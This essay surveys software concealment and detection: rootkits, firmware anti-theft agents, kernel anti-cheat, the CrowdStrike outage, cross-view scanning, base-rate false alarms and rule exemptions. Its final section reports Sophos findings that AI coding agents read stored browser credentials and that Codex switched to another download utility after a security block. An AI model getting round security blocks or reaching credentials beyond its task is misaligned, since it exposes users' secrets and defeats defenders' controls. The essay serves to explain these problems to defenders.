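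Some defenders went further and argued that developers need rootkit techniques because operating systems do not provide good enough ways to hide data. Harley and Lee, in *The Root of All Evil?*, cite Hoglund for this view and list proposed uses, including copy protection, backups, system recovery, employee monitoring, tracking intruders and protecting security software from attack.

Permissions can handle several of these. System Restore, for example, is a system recovery tool that works without cloaking. Copy protection is harder because the person it restricts is often the computer's owner, who can change any permission on the machine, so Sony could not have solved its problem by copying System Restore. For such products, Russinovich's advice amounts to telling the company to accept weaker protection or find a method that does not depend on controlling the customer's computer.

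Harley and Lee also feared that a backlash would harm useful software. Some security products intercept the same Windows functions as rootkits do to spot attacks, and a law against rootkit-like technology might cover them too. This is a good reason to word any rule carefully, but Russinovich objected to software that hides things, and a product can intercept a Windows function without removing anything from the list the user sees.

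Customers sometimes want software to hide folders. Hypponen told Naraine that F-Secure had seen about a dozen companies hide folders, and that some of their products did so openly, for purposes such as parental controls. A parent who buys such a program knows that it hides a folder from the child. Hypponen called this a grey area, but warned that someone malicious might still use the hidden folder.

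### Hiding from an intruder and hiding from the owner

The strongest case for concealment is the honeypot, a decoy computer. Defenders let intruders break into it and record what they do. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2003) traces the problem of watching an intruder unnoticed to the 1980s, when Cliff Stoll faced it at Berkeley. He recorded the intruder's keystrokes from the communication lines leading into the computer, so he did not need to hide anything on the machine.

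Once intruders began to encrypt their connections, researchers could no longer read the traffic in this way. The Honeynet Project experimented with kernel rootkits instead and developed Sebek, a tool that recorded keystrokes from within the decoy's kernel, as Help Net Security's *Know Your Enemy* describes. Sebek had to stay hidden because an intruder who noticed it could leave or behave differently.

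Most of Russinovich's objections carry little weight when the hidden software is a monitoring tool on a decoy machine. The decoy's owner installed the tool, knows where it is, and can update it. If the machine crashes, the owner knows to suspect the tool. Nobody does real work on a decoy, so an incomplete backup matters little, and the researchers want to study any malware on it.

Even so, according to a notice on the Honeypots mailing list, probably nobody could make a version of Sebek that stayed undetectable once an attacker had privileged access. *Announcing the publication of Know Your Tools* (Seifert, 2010) introduced a later tool, Qebek, as an attempt to make the monitoring less visible. Qebek was built around QEMU, a program that runs a simulated computer inside a real one, so researchers can watch the decoy from outside, much as Stoll did, and have less to hide within it. This is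 close to the kind of redesign that Russinovich recommended.

Hiding from an attacker is harder to justify on a computer that someone uses every day. A driver that removes a file from Windows listings normally hides it from every user and program, including the owner and the owner's virus scanner. Anti-theft software has this problem because a laptop thief uses the same file manager as the owner did. The company can tell the owner about the software and provide a separate way to check, update and remove it. This would answer much of Russinovich's concern about control, but other programs might still be able to use the cloak to hide, and a technician who did not know about it could misdiagnose a fault.

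Russinovich applied his rule even to software that hid things on the user's behalf. Alcohol and Daemon Tools let people use a copy of a disc on their hard drive as if it were the real disc. In *Using Rootkits to Defeat Digital Rights Management*, Russinovich (2006) found compelling evidence, though no proof, that both programs used rootkit techniques to get past copy protection. He thought evading copy protection was unethical and, separately, that these products had no more reason than any others to use a rootkit.

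The distinction between owners and attackers doesn't fit anti-cheating software well. A game company may want to hide its checks from cheats, but the person cheating is often the owner of the computer.

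## Visible software with deep privileges: anti-theft, anti-cheat and security products

Anti-theft agents, anti-cheat drivers and security sensors usually appear in ordinary listings, so most of the objections to Norton's hidden folder do not apply to them. The concern is that they run with high privileges and persist, in some cases even after Windows is reinstalled. A flaw in one of them can crash the whole machine or let an attacker in, even if the owner knows the program is there.

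### Anti-theft agents in firmware

A thief can remove ordinary tracking software from a stolen laptop by wiping the disk. Absolute Software, a Canadian company, therefore keeps part of its tracking agent in the firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer before Windows loads. If the agent is missing, the firmware puts a small program back on the disk, and that program downloads the rest. Absolute has sold the agent under the names Computrace and LoJack.

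Owners can use the agent to locate a stolen laptop, and companies also use it to track their computers and run scripts on them remotely. Absolute advertises that the agent survives hard drive replacements and firmware updates. According to the company, close to 30 manufacturers have built the technology into more than 600 million devices, where it stays dormant until a customer buys the product and installs the agent.

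In 2014 researchers at Kaspersky Lab reported finding Absolute's Computrace agent active on computers whose owners said they had never installed it. *Absolute Computrace Revisited*, published on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, says the work began when a colleague's own laptop kept recording crashes, which the researchers traced to Absolute's software. On another laptop, file dates showed that the owner first started Windows at 20:31 on the day of purchase and that the agent had downloaded an update by 21:29. Absolute's support staff could not find the suspect machines' serial numbers in their database. The researchers never learned who had activated the agent, or why.

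They estimated that the agent might be active on more than two million computers but did not know how many owners had chosen it. They checked more than 150 configurations in local shops and found one active agent, on a laptop that an earlier buyer had returned. This suggests that few new computers came with the agent running.

Owners who noticed the agent would have had trouble identifying it. The small program carried no digital signature and no company name. The full agent ran as a service named "Remote Procedure Call (RPC) Net", which, like the false name of Sony's background program, sounds like part of Windows. The agent also ran some of its code inside other programs. The researchers knew of no other legitimate software that did this the same way, though malware often did.

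Absolute rejected the findings. Researchers at Core Security had already described weaknesses in the agent, and The Register's *Devs angrily dismiss Absolute Computrace rootkit accusation* (2014) reports that Absolute said it had settled the matter five years earlier. Paganini's *FAQ on Absolute Computrace case* (2014) includes a reply in which the company referred to "perceived vulnerabilities". Kaspersky had no proof at the time that anyone had used the agent for attacks. WeLiveSecurity (2018), the news site of the security company ESET, later reported that attackers had used altered copies of the agent against a few government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

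In Kaspersky's *Good Software Can Go Bad*, the researcher Vitaly Kamluk argues that Absolute should tell owners about running agents and explain how to turn them off. Owners could not always turn the agent off themselves. Each manufacturer decided whether to include a setting for it in the firmware menus, and some laptops had none.

Dell's *Computrace*, a support page last updated in 2025, describes a clearer arrangement, in which the firmware activates the feature only after it receives a signed message from Absolute's servers. This should make unexplained activations less likely. Dell's default setting is "Enabled", which means only that the firmware is ready for the message. An owner can permanently disable the feature before it is activated, but activation locks the setting. This stops a thief from turning it off, but it would also stop someone who bought the laptop second-hand without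 knowing about the feature.

Lenovo used firmware in a similar way, with much less benefit to the owner. PCWorld reported that the Lenovo Service Engine automatically downloaded Lenovo's programs, even after a clean installation of Windows. Many people reinstall Windows to get rid of such programs. Microsoft allowed the general technique through the Windows Platform Binary Table, a feature that lets firmware give Windows a program to run at startup.

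In the spring of 2015 an independent researcher found a security flaw in Lenovo's version. CISA's *Lenovo Service Engine (LSE) BIOS Vulnerability* (2015), a US government alert, warned that a remote attacker might be able to take control of an affected computer. Microsoft then published new security guidelines for the technique, and Lenovo admitted in a statement carried by WRAL TechWire that its use of the technique was "not consistent" with them. Dozens of consumer models had the engine. Lenovo removed it from computers shipped after June and gave existing owners a firmware update and a program to disable it.

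### Anti-cheat drivers

Game companies began installing kernel drivers because cheaters were already using the kernel, where a cheat can hide from any checker in user mode. Koskinas, who directs anti-cheat work at Riot Games, says in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space* that this is why most competitive games now include a driver. Riot makes *League of Legends* and the shooting game *Valorant*. Its driver, Vanguard, dates from April 2020, according to the encyclopedia article *Riot Vanguard*.

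Game companies can detect some cheating without inspecting the player's computer. Riot's servers reject impossible moves, such as a player gaining infinite ammunition, and its server software for *Valorant* also bans people whose performance is blatantly unnatural. But in a fast shooting game, the player's computer has to receive some information that the player should not yet see, such as the position of an approaching enemy. Cheating software can read that information without sending anything suspicious to the server.

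Until June 2026, Vanguard's driver always started with the computer, even if the owner did not play that day. Koskinas explains that a cheat could otherwise get into the kernel before the game started and hide from any driver that loaded later. Vanguard watches for drivers that cheaters are known to misuse and shuts itself down if one appears. If Vanguard is still running when the game starts, Riot takes this as a sign that nobody has used one of those drivers since the computer started.

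Players can see Vanguard's icon on the taskbar and can uninstall the software, but Riot's games require it. *Riot Vanguard* reports much criticism of the driver as intrusive, and Koskinas jokes that almost nobody is happy to install it.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much players gain in return. Riot finds cheaters in about 0.7% of ranked matches on PC, but that figure includes only the cheaters it catches. Koskinas gives percentages of players and matches, but not the total number of computers running Vanguard. He does make a good case for Vanguard's detection method, which concentrates on the ways cheats get into the kernel, much as a behavioural rule would. This approach matters more now that people use AI coding agents to write cheats, many of them unique to one player.

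Anti-cheat drivers can also create risks for other computer users. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had misused the driver from miHoYo's role-playing game *Genshin Impact* in a ransomware attack. Windows accepted the driver because it carried a valid digital signature.

These drivers depend so closely on Windows that they also limit where people can play. Homola (2026) writes in *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* that Valve's new Steam Machine, a gaming computer that does not use Windows, runs almost everything except the biggest online games with kernel anti-cheat, such as *Battlefield*, *Valorant* and *Call of Duty*. Changes to Windows may also cause problems. TweakTown's *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6* (2026) describes reports that a September test version of a Windows update was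 crashing several games with anti-cheat software.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Security companies have a better claim to kernel access than game companies do, because customers pay them to watch everything else on the computer. CrowdStrike's Falcon, for example, is an endpoint detection product that organisations choose to install on their machines. A kernel driver lets this kind of product start early, monitor what programs do with files, and block an action before it takes effect. It also makes the product harder for an intruder to turn off. The organisation can remove the product, but an employee using the computer usually can't.

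In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Warren's *Microsoft is building new Windows security features to prevent another CrowdStrike incident*. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) attributes the crashes to an improperly tested update. CrowdStrike's sensor ran in the kernel, so its failure brought down all of Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they started, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

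No attacker took part in the CrowdStrike outage. Customers knew they had the company's sensor and wanted it, so removing every concealed program from their computers would not have prevented the outage.

### Blocklists and stricter driver signing

Windows normally requires a digital signature on every kernel driver. The signature identifies the company that signed the driver and shows that nobody has changed it since, but the driver may still have flaws. When someone finds a flaw, the maker can usually release a corrected version and withdraw trust from the old one. Koskinas gives the example of a keyboard whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Nobody will write a new driver for it, so the owner would have to give up the keyboard if Windows stopped accepting the old one.

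Microsoft maintains a blocklist of drivers with known flaws, which Windows does not load if the relevant protection is turned on. But the list is incomplete. According to Koskinas, cheaters can still choose from hundreds of flawed drivers, and Microsoft cannot block many of them outright without harming a lot of customers. Riot has the same problem with Vanguard's own list, because some players need these drivers for ordinary hardware. Koskinas estimates that nearly a third of what Vanguard does concerns flawed drivers.

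Like a malware signature, a blocklist misses anything new, so Microsoft has also narrowed the range of drivers that Windows accepts. Under an older scheme called cross-signing, driver makers could get signatures through outside certificate companies. Microsoft closed the scheme, but for years Windows still trusted drivers signed under it. According to *A critical Windows security fix puts legacy hardware on borrowed time* (2026), Microsoft said the scheme had led to "abuse and credential theft".

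In April 2026 Microsoft began withdrawing this trust from drivers that have not passed its Windows Hardware Compatibility Program. Neowin's *Microsoft is changing a Windows kernel policy that's been around for decades* describes the change as part of a wider effort to make Windows more secure and robust. Microsoft acknowledged that some older products might stop working, so it first introduced the policy in an "evaluation mode". The blocklist is still needed, because a driver that passes Microsoft's checks may later turn out to have a flaw.

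### How Vanguard stopped running all day

On 24 June 2026 (the date Notebookcheck gives), Riot announced that players with sufficiently secure computers could have Vanguard start with the game and stop afterwards. Riot could offer this because Microsoft had added a tamper-resistant record of drivers to Windows 11 version 25H2.

The record relies on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that works separately from the main operating system. When Windows loads a driver, it calculates a hash, a fingerprint of the driver's contents. The TPM combines this with the value it already holds and stores the result:

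new value = hash(old value, driver's hash)

Software can extend the chain but cannot reset it to an earlier value. If a cheat loads a flawed driver and then removes it, the driver's fingerprint has already affected the stored value. When the game starts, Vanguard can obtain the list of drivers that Windows has loaded since startup. Removing an entry from that list would make it inconsistent with the value in the TPM. Vanguard can therefore learn which drivers ran before it started.

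The list contains each driver's name and hash, and Koskinas says it includes no personal information. But the TPM also holds a permanent key from the factory, which Riot could use to ban a particular machine. A player who wants Vanguard to run less often therefore has to turn on a component that can identify the computer.

Riot's set of requirements, Vanguard Pre-Check, includes other protections that verify Windows as it starts, check kernel code before it runs, and restrict what add-in hardware can read from memory. Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026) counts six security checks in total. In June, about 34% of Riot's players met the requirements, and roughly 3% had hardware that could not support them. Most of the rest would have to change settings, sometimes in firmware menus, where Koskinas warns that mistakes are easy to make.

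On-demand mode was still optional in November 2026, when GamerGuru's *League of Legends Vanguard on-demand mode* (2026) explained how eligible players could turn it on. Koskinas says Riot may add more checks but plans to keep them optional for most people, with possible exceptions for the highest ranks, the most competitive parts of its games and unusual devices. Vanguard still runs in the kernel during play and still starts with Windows for everyone who has not switched. According to Windows Forum, Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye, which many other games use, have different policies, so Riot's change does not represent the whole industry.

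### Moving security software out of the kernel

In 2019, several years before the CrowdStrike outage, Apple introduced the Endpoint Security framework for macOS, which lets security products work outside the kernel. Apple's code collects information about activity on the computer and passes it to the security product, which runs in user mode. According to Plushcap's summary of a post by the security company Elastic, the framework is simpler to use than a Windows file driver but gives developers less control. Developers also need Apple's permission to use it.

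Microsoft's version grew out of a meeting with security companies in September 2024, two months after the outage. Microsoft announced a private preview in June 2025 and made the Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* explains that a security product can now run in user mode while Windows notifies it of file, process, registry and other activity, and that the product can have Windows block an action. If a product or one of its rules causes a problem during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to get the computer working again. These could be especially useful in a case like CrowdStrike's, where machines crashed repeatedly as they started.

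Few customers will have noticed a difference yet. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to have products on the platform by the end of 2026, and six other companies, including CrowdStrike and Microsoft itself, have announced dates in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's Defender will at first use the platform only in a preview version.

Some companies will probably keep their kernel drivers as well. Alex Ionescu of CrowdStrike calls the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have. Microsoft says the platform will reduce reliance on kernel drivers, which doesn't require companies to give them up.

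ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* warns that reducing kernel access could make it harder for security companies to protect computers. The worry is reasonable, because an intruder who controls the kernel can deceive a security product running in user mode, just as a cheat can deceive a game. Sophos says some of its techniques reach deep into Windows. A replacement that did only part of what those techniques do would leave gaps in protection.

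Security companies would also become more dependent on Microsoft, which sells a competing product and would decide what information they receive. Warren reports that Microsoft has faced pressure from partners and regulators over access to the kernel. Microsoft's plan to move Defender to the same platform may ease some of the concern about competition, particularly if Defender eventually has no extra access.

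Microsoft argues that security products can keep the information and blocking powers they need while Windows does the work in the kernel. Each company then has less kernel code to write and maintain. Other Windows protections, including those that Riot requires, make it harder for an intruder to reach the kernel. But products that rely on the platform will all get their information from the same Microsoft code, so a flaw or omission there could affect all of them.

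A critic quoted in BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* thinks the programme addresses a problem that most security companies don't have. The critic argues that CrowdStrike was unusual in putting so much of its changeable logic in a kernel driver, that it released an update without proper testing, and that Microsoft then used the outage to argue against other companies' kernel access.

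The critic has a point about the cause, since better testing might have prevented the outage. Security companies can also release updates to a small group of computers first, and Sophos says it discussed safer release methods with Microsoft at the 2024 meeting. But some errors will get past any test, and they usually do less damage in user mode.

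## How hidden software is detected and what each exemption costs

Defenders can find Vanguard or CrowdStrike's sensor in ordinary listings, but to find software that hides, they compare two listings. This method, called cross-view detection, exposed Sony BMG's rootkit. It grew out of Russinovich's RootkitRevealer and Microsoft's Strider GhostBuster research project, which published its first report in 2004. Cross-view detection works best when only intruders hide things, so every legitimate product that hides makes the results harder to interpret.

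### Comparing two listings of one machine

Wang, Beck and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, call the two listings "the lie" and "the truth". GhostBuster looks for hidden files in three steps:

1. It requests a list of files from Windows in the usual way, as a file manager would. If a rootkit is running, it removes its own files from the answer.
2. It reads the disk's master table of files directly, below the level at which the rootkit interferes.
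3. It compares the two lists. Any file that appears only in the second list is hidden.

GhostBuster checks registry entries and running programs in a similar way. Running programs are harder to check because some rootkits delete their entry from the kernel's list of active processes, so it is missing from both listings. For these cases, an advanced mode reads a different kernel record that Windows keeps for other purposes.

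A rootkit with enough privilege could also tamper with the second scan. The more reliable version of the test therefore starts the computer from a clean CD and reads the disk while the rootkit is not running. This requires a restart, and the researchers expected people to do it only occasionally or when they already suspected something.

Wang and Beck (2005) write in *Fast User-Mode Rootkit Scanner for the Enterprise* that RootkitRevealer uses the same technique. They also built a faster scanner and ran it on more than 200,000 computers. It finds only rootkits that work in user mode, but these made up over 90% of the rootkit cases that businesses had reported to a major support organisation. Wang and Beck describe several real infections that the scanner found, but they don't give the total number of infections or the false-alarm rate.

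An older approach compares a computer with an earlier snapshot. It can catch malware that doesn't hide, but it also reports every legitimate update. Wang and colleagues expected cross-view detection to produce few or no false alarms "because legitimate programs rarely hide". When they tried GhostBuster on eight computers, scanning from within Windows for hidden files raised no false alarms. The version that restarts the computer from a CD wrongly reported a few files, mostly logs and temporary files that had changed during the restart. The sample was small, and the result depends on what the computers' owners had installed.

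The researchers also tested GhostBuster on ten programs that hide files, including four commercial products that people buy to hide their own folders. GhostBuster found the hidden files in every case. Someone who had bought one of these products would learn nothing new from GhostBuster's report.

A legitimate product can also produce so many harmless results that the useful ones are hard to find. Besides Norton's folder, which people had learned to dismiss, Russinovich warns of Kaspersky's antivirus program, which made RootkitRevealer report a hidden item for every file on an NTFS disk. Wang and colleagues had considered whether an intruder might hide many innocent files to distract the user. They thought this would fail because so many hidden files would itself be a serious anomaly, but on a computer with Kaspersky's program, that many was normal.

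### How rootkits responded

Cross-view detection works only if the rootkit hides from the scanner. If a rootkit hides nothing from the scanner, the two listings match and the scanner reports nothing. Microsoft's *Updated RootkitRevealer* reports that the company's support staff had found customers' computers infected with copies of Hacker Defender, then a popular rootkit, that targeted RootkitRevealer.

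GhostBuster's developers responded by running the comparison from inside every program on the computer, including the virus scanner. In one demonstration, a virus scanner had a signature for Hacker Defender but could not see the files it needed to check. GhostBuster found the hidden entries when the researchers ran it inside the scanner. The comparison exposes a rootkit that hides from the scanner, and the scanner can match the signature of one that does not hide.

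The first GhostBuster report, *Strider GhostBuster*, concludes that "the best way to hide is not trying to hide". A program with a misleading name, for example, appears under that name in both listings. Wang and colleagues also say that their method does not cover code stored where Windows has no standard way to list it, such as a computer's firmware. The method would therefore not have found the part of Absolute's agent stored in firmware.

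### Why rare attacks make alarms unreliable

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. In a town of 10,000, about 100 healthy people would test positive along with the one who is sick, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. People who ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is, greatly overestimate that chance.

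Bayes' rule gives the correct figure. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is:

P(I given A) = P(I) × P(A given I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A given I) + P(not I) × P(A given not I)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are intrusions and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also raise one. When intrusions are rare, P(not I) is close to 1, so even a small false alarm rate can dominate the result.

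Axelsson applied the rule to a small network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

Catching more intrusions raises the share of alarms that are real much less than reducing false alarms does. At the lower rate of false alarms, 58% of alarms are still real even if the detector catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on these systems is their ability to avoid false alarms.

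He had to guess how often intrusions happen, but later measurements support his argument. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites a study of a working security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks.

People stop investigating alarms that are usually false. Axelsson cites a 1948 observation that an intruder does best to tackle a building's alarm system during working hours, when guards are more used to false alarms.

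### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An organisation has 10,000 computers, and intruders have put hidden software on 5 of them. A cross-view scanner catches 90% of the compromised machines and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. On average, a scan of the whole network gives 4.5 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so 31% of the alerts are real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

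0.0005 × 0.9 ÷ (0.0005 × 0.9 + 0.9995 × 0.001) ≈ 0.31

A small security team could examine all 14 or 15 machines.

The organisation then installs a backup product that hides a folder on 2,000 of its computers. The scanner works exactly as before and reports every one of these folders, so now only about 0.2% of its alerts point to an intruder.

The security team can exempt those 2,000 computers, which brings the share of alerts that are real back to 31%. But if the intruders are evenly spread, one of the five compromised machines is exempt, and the scanner loses a fifth of its detections. If the intruders learn about the exemption and use only exempt machines, it loses all of them.

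| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legitimate product hides anything | 4.5 | about 10 | 31% |
| A product hides a folder on 2,000 machines | 4.5 | about 2,008 | 0.2% |
| Those machines are exempt, intruders evenly spread | 3.6 | about 8 | 31% |
| Those machines are exempt, intruders only on them | 0 | about 8 | 0% |

The share of real alerts is the same in the first and third rows, so a team that watched only this figure would not notice that the exemption had weakened its detection. A team that gets used to ignoring hidden folders has made the same exemption without writing it down.

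The team could instead exempt only the product's own folder and keep looking for anything else hidden on those machines. This would sacrifice much less detection, but an intruder could still hide files in the folder if other programs can write to it, as they could with Norton's. Russinovich decided against offering even this exemption in RootkitRevealer. The tool can leave out NTFS's bookkeeping files but has no other way to filter its results, because a rootkit could take advantage of any filter.

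### How exemptions pile up

Security teams also add exemptions to behavioural rules, usually because a rule keeps raising alarms about a harmless program. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied what happens to these exemptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that many organisations use. In about nine years of changes to the collection, they found 1,642 that added exemptions and 304 that removed them. They estimate that 86.7% of exemptions were still in force three years after being added.

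An automated test identified these changes, and one person labelled 120 changes by hand to check it. The labeller agreed with 83% of the new exemptions the test reported, excluding cases the labeller could not decide. The test misses some changes, such as those that replace several specific exemptions with a single broad one, so the real imbalance may be greater.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest that exemptions last because they remove the alarms that would lead someone to review them. They say this explanation fits the data, but they did not test it directly. About three-quarters of the removals came within a year of the exemption, when somebody probably still remembered it. Exemptions also lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for a given attack technique, although only 71 exemptions were of this kind.

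One rule in the collection raises an alarm when a program loads a Windows component for handling backup snapshots. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting a victim's files. For the first 15 months, the rule's maintainers exempted only specific programs. In October 2022 they also exempted everything in the main folders where Windows programs are installed, and added a note in which they told users to replace this exemption with the exact programs they needed. The broad exemption was still in the rule three and a half years later, and any organisation that copied the rule without following the note had the same exemption.

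An exemption is riskier if an intruder can easily qualify for it. Many of the exemptions depended on a file's name or location. Of these, 64% would apply to any program with a suitable file name, even one without special rights, while 33% required permission to write to a protected system folder. The rules are public, so intruders can read the exemptions. The study did not look for attacks that used them, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U cite an earlier experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a real company network.

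They recommend starting with the 12% of these exemptions that are both broad and easy to qualify for, and leaving alone the 18% that are narrow and require special rights. They also propose giving each exemption a review date, which would help with the problem they describe because the reminder would not depend on an alarm. A reviewer would still need to know whether the exempted program is harmless on that network, and could not learn this from the text of the rule.

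### Cohen's proof and the question of permission

Better engineering can reduce mistakes, but no program can recognise every virus without error. Cohen (1984) proved this in *Cure of Computer Viruses* for viruses in the strict sense, which are programs that infect other programs by adding a copy of themselves, possibly altered.

His proof supposes that a perfect detector exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and acts contrary to the result. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, it infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs, so it is a virus. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

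The proof rules out only perfect detection. Cohen points out that for any particular virus, some method can detect it, and for any particular method, some virus can evade it. He suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms in return for catching many viruses. Evans (2017) makes a similar point in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writing that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cross-view detection is useful partly because checking whether two listings differ is an easier problem.

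Cohen also considered detecting viruses by what they do. A virus uses the same operating system services as other programs, so a detector would need a definition of legitimate use of those services. He gives the example of a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. Programmers often use a compiler to produce a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition, though nobody would want a detector to block it.

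Authorisation is a separate difficulty because software's behaviour does not show what the owner agreed to. A scan gives the same result whether a parent installs a folder-hiding program on a young child's computer or a husband secretly installs it on his wife's laptop.

Security rules often correctly flag activity that turns out to have a business reason. This was true of 49% of alerts at the security centre in the study that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U cite, and staff still had to find out why the activity had happened. An organisation can make this easier by recording what it has approved, but records cannot overcome the limit that Cohen proved.

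### Anomaly detection outside the laboratory

An anomaly detector can learn that an approved backup program running every night is normal, so nobody has to write an exemption for it. But it may also learn to treat an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder is already present during training. Axelsson warned that an attacker could deliberately train a system to accept hostile activity. In his review, every result for an anomaly detector had a false-alarm rate at least ten times higher than his example allowed.

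Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave an influential explanation of why these detectors disappoint in practice. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises the central fault as a "closed-world assumption", meaning that the detector treats its training data as a complete picture of normal activity. Real networks are much more varied than the standard datasets researchers use, so the detector classifies much harmless activity as abnormal.

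Recent tests show the problem persists. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) evaluates detectors that record how programs, files and network connections affect one another. The researchers trained the detectors on one day of data and tested them on the following week. On computers whose activity kept changing, the detectors raised many false alarms. For two of the detectors, about half the false alarms came from activity that was in the training data but was rare. Others came from entirely new activity, or from changes in details such as file names and internet addresses. A longer training period might have helped with the rare activity, but could not have covered everything new.

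Good results on standard datasets can also mislead. *GRASP* (2026) criticises recent studies that report detecting attacks almost perfectly while flagging nothing else. At least one of the datasets also contains harmless changes in behaviour that an anomaly detector should notice, so a detector that flags only the attacks may be succeeding because it fits that dataset well. *GRASP* also faults earlier work for not examining false alarms, some of which may be undocumented attacks.

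Several newer systems try to make alarms easier to understand or add information about attacks. *IDSForge* (2026) argues that existing detectors reduce activity to a single score, which is hard to interpret and becomes less reliable as a network changes. Its system learns rules meant to explain each alarm, and operators can mark alarms as false while it runs. Readable rules should help an analyst decide whether an alarm matters. But if the system learns to ignore whatever operators mark as false, those decisions could accumulate as the exemptions in SigmaHQ did.

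*OMNISEC* (2025), which uses a large language model to help detect intrusions, attributes many false alarms to detectors' lack of knowledge about attacks. It cites a study that used generated examples of attacks to remove 73% of the false alarms from a detector called Kairos. In the illustrative network above, removing 73% of the false alerts without missing any more intruders would raise the share of alerts that are real from 31% to about 63%. But if the backup product hides folders on 2,000 machines, the same reduction would leave that share below 1%.

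Some detectors look up written information about threats and use a language model to reason about it. An organisation could add a list of its approved software to these sources, so that the detector could consider whether a program is permitted as well as how it behaves. But *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection* examines attacks that plant false information in such sources or slip instructions into the text the model reads. Anyone who can change the approved list could add their own program to it.

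## Why ordinary AI agents set off intrusion alarms

Many software developers now let AI agents run commands on their computers, and these agents often set off behavioural rules that security companies wrote to catch intruders. For example, an agent that reads a saved password to finish a task can raise the same alarm as an intruder stealing one. Conversely, an attacker who takes over an approved agent can do harm through actions that look normal.

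### What Sophos recorded in one week

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026) covers seven days of June data from Windows computers. The company looked for detection rules that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex had set off, directly or through programs they started. It grouped the rules mostly by the categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and counted computers rather than alarms.

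Some of the rules block an action, while others silently record it. Among the blocking rules, credential access (getting at passwords and other login data) made up 56.2% of the total, and execution (running code in ways that attackers favour) made up 28.8%. Another 4.1% came from a protection that stopped agents from running programs with low reputation scores. None of the programs Sophos examined in this group appeared malicious.

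The breakdown was different for the silent rules. Evasion, the category for avoiding security tools, made up 38.5%, and command and control made up 34.0%. Command and control is the traffic between an intruder and a computer they have broken into. Agents set off these rules because they contact remote services, start other programs and write commands in forms that attackers also use.

Sophos reports all these figures as shares of a total it does not give. It also doesn't say how many computers had agents, so readers cannot work out how likely an agent is to set off a rule. The total may have been small, because the three shares for blocking rules fit counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73, though they also fit larger totals. The data cover one company's customers for one week, and Sophos calls them "a first-pass, short signal dump". Sophos also inferred the agents' intent from context.

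### What the agents were doing

The most common credential rule blocks programs that decrypt login data saved by a web browser. One trigger was GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents. One of its skills decrypted saved browser data so that an agent could operate a browser. Sophos considers this "almost certainly benign" but thinks blocking it was right, because password thieves do the same thing.

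In another case, Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows. It was running in a mode that lets it act without asking the user for permission, which Anthropic's documentation warns against. According to Sophos, this activity would have been enough for one of its analysts to call the customer.

Some alarms had more to do with how agents write commands. One rule, more than five years old, detects text formatting that attackers used to disguise commands. Agents now produce similar formatting in ordinary work, and Sophos has adjusted the rule to raise fewer false alarms.

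Sophos blocked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, when it tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder so that it would run whenever the user logged in. The file's name suggested that it was connected to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos could not see what the script did. It may have been a harmless convenience, but there isn't enough evidence to call the block a false alarm.

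### Switching methods after a block

Codex set off several alarms while trying to download Python from its official website. It first used a Windows utility that attackers often misuse for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried several variations and, about ten minutes after its first attempt, switched to a second utility, which a different rule blocked.

Defenders used to treat switching to a new method after a failed step as a sign of a human intruder. Most malware follows instructions written in advance, so when a step fails, it can only stop, retry or use an alternative its author included. A person can read the error message and think of something else. An AI agent can do this too, and people value coding agents partly because they keep working on a problem when a command fails.

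A switch of methods after a block still suggests that someone or something is responding to the block, but it is weaker evidence of an intruder than it used to be, because an employee's own agent may be responsible. Sophos says harmless agents now do this "routinely", but it describes only one case in detail and does not count the others. Switching methods was never conclusive evidence, since a system administrator may also try a second tool when the first fails.

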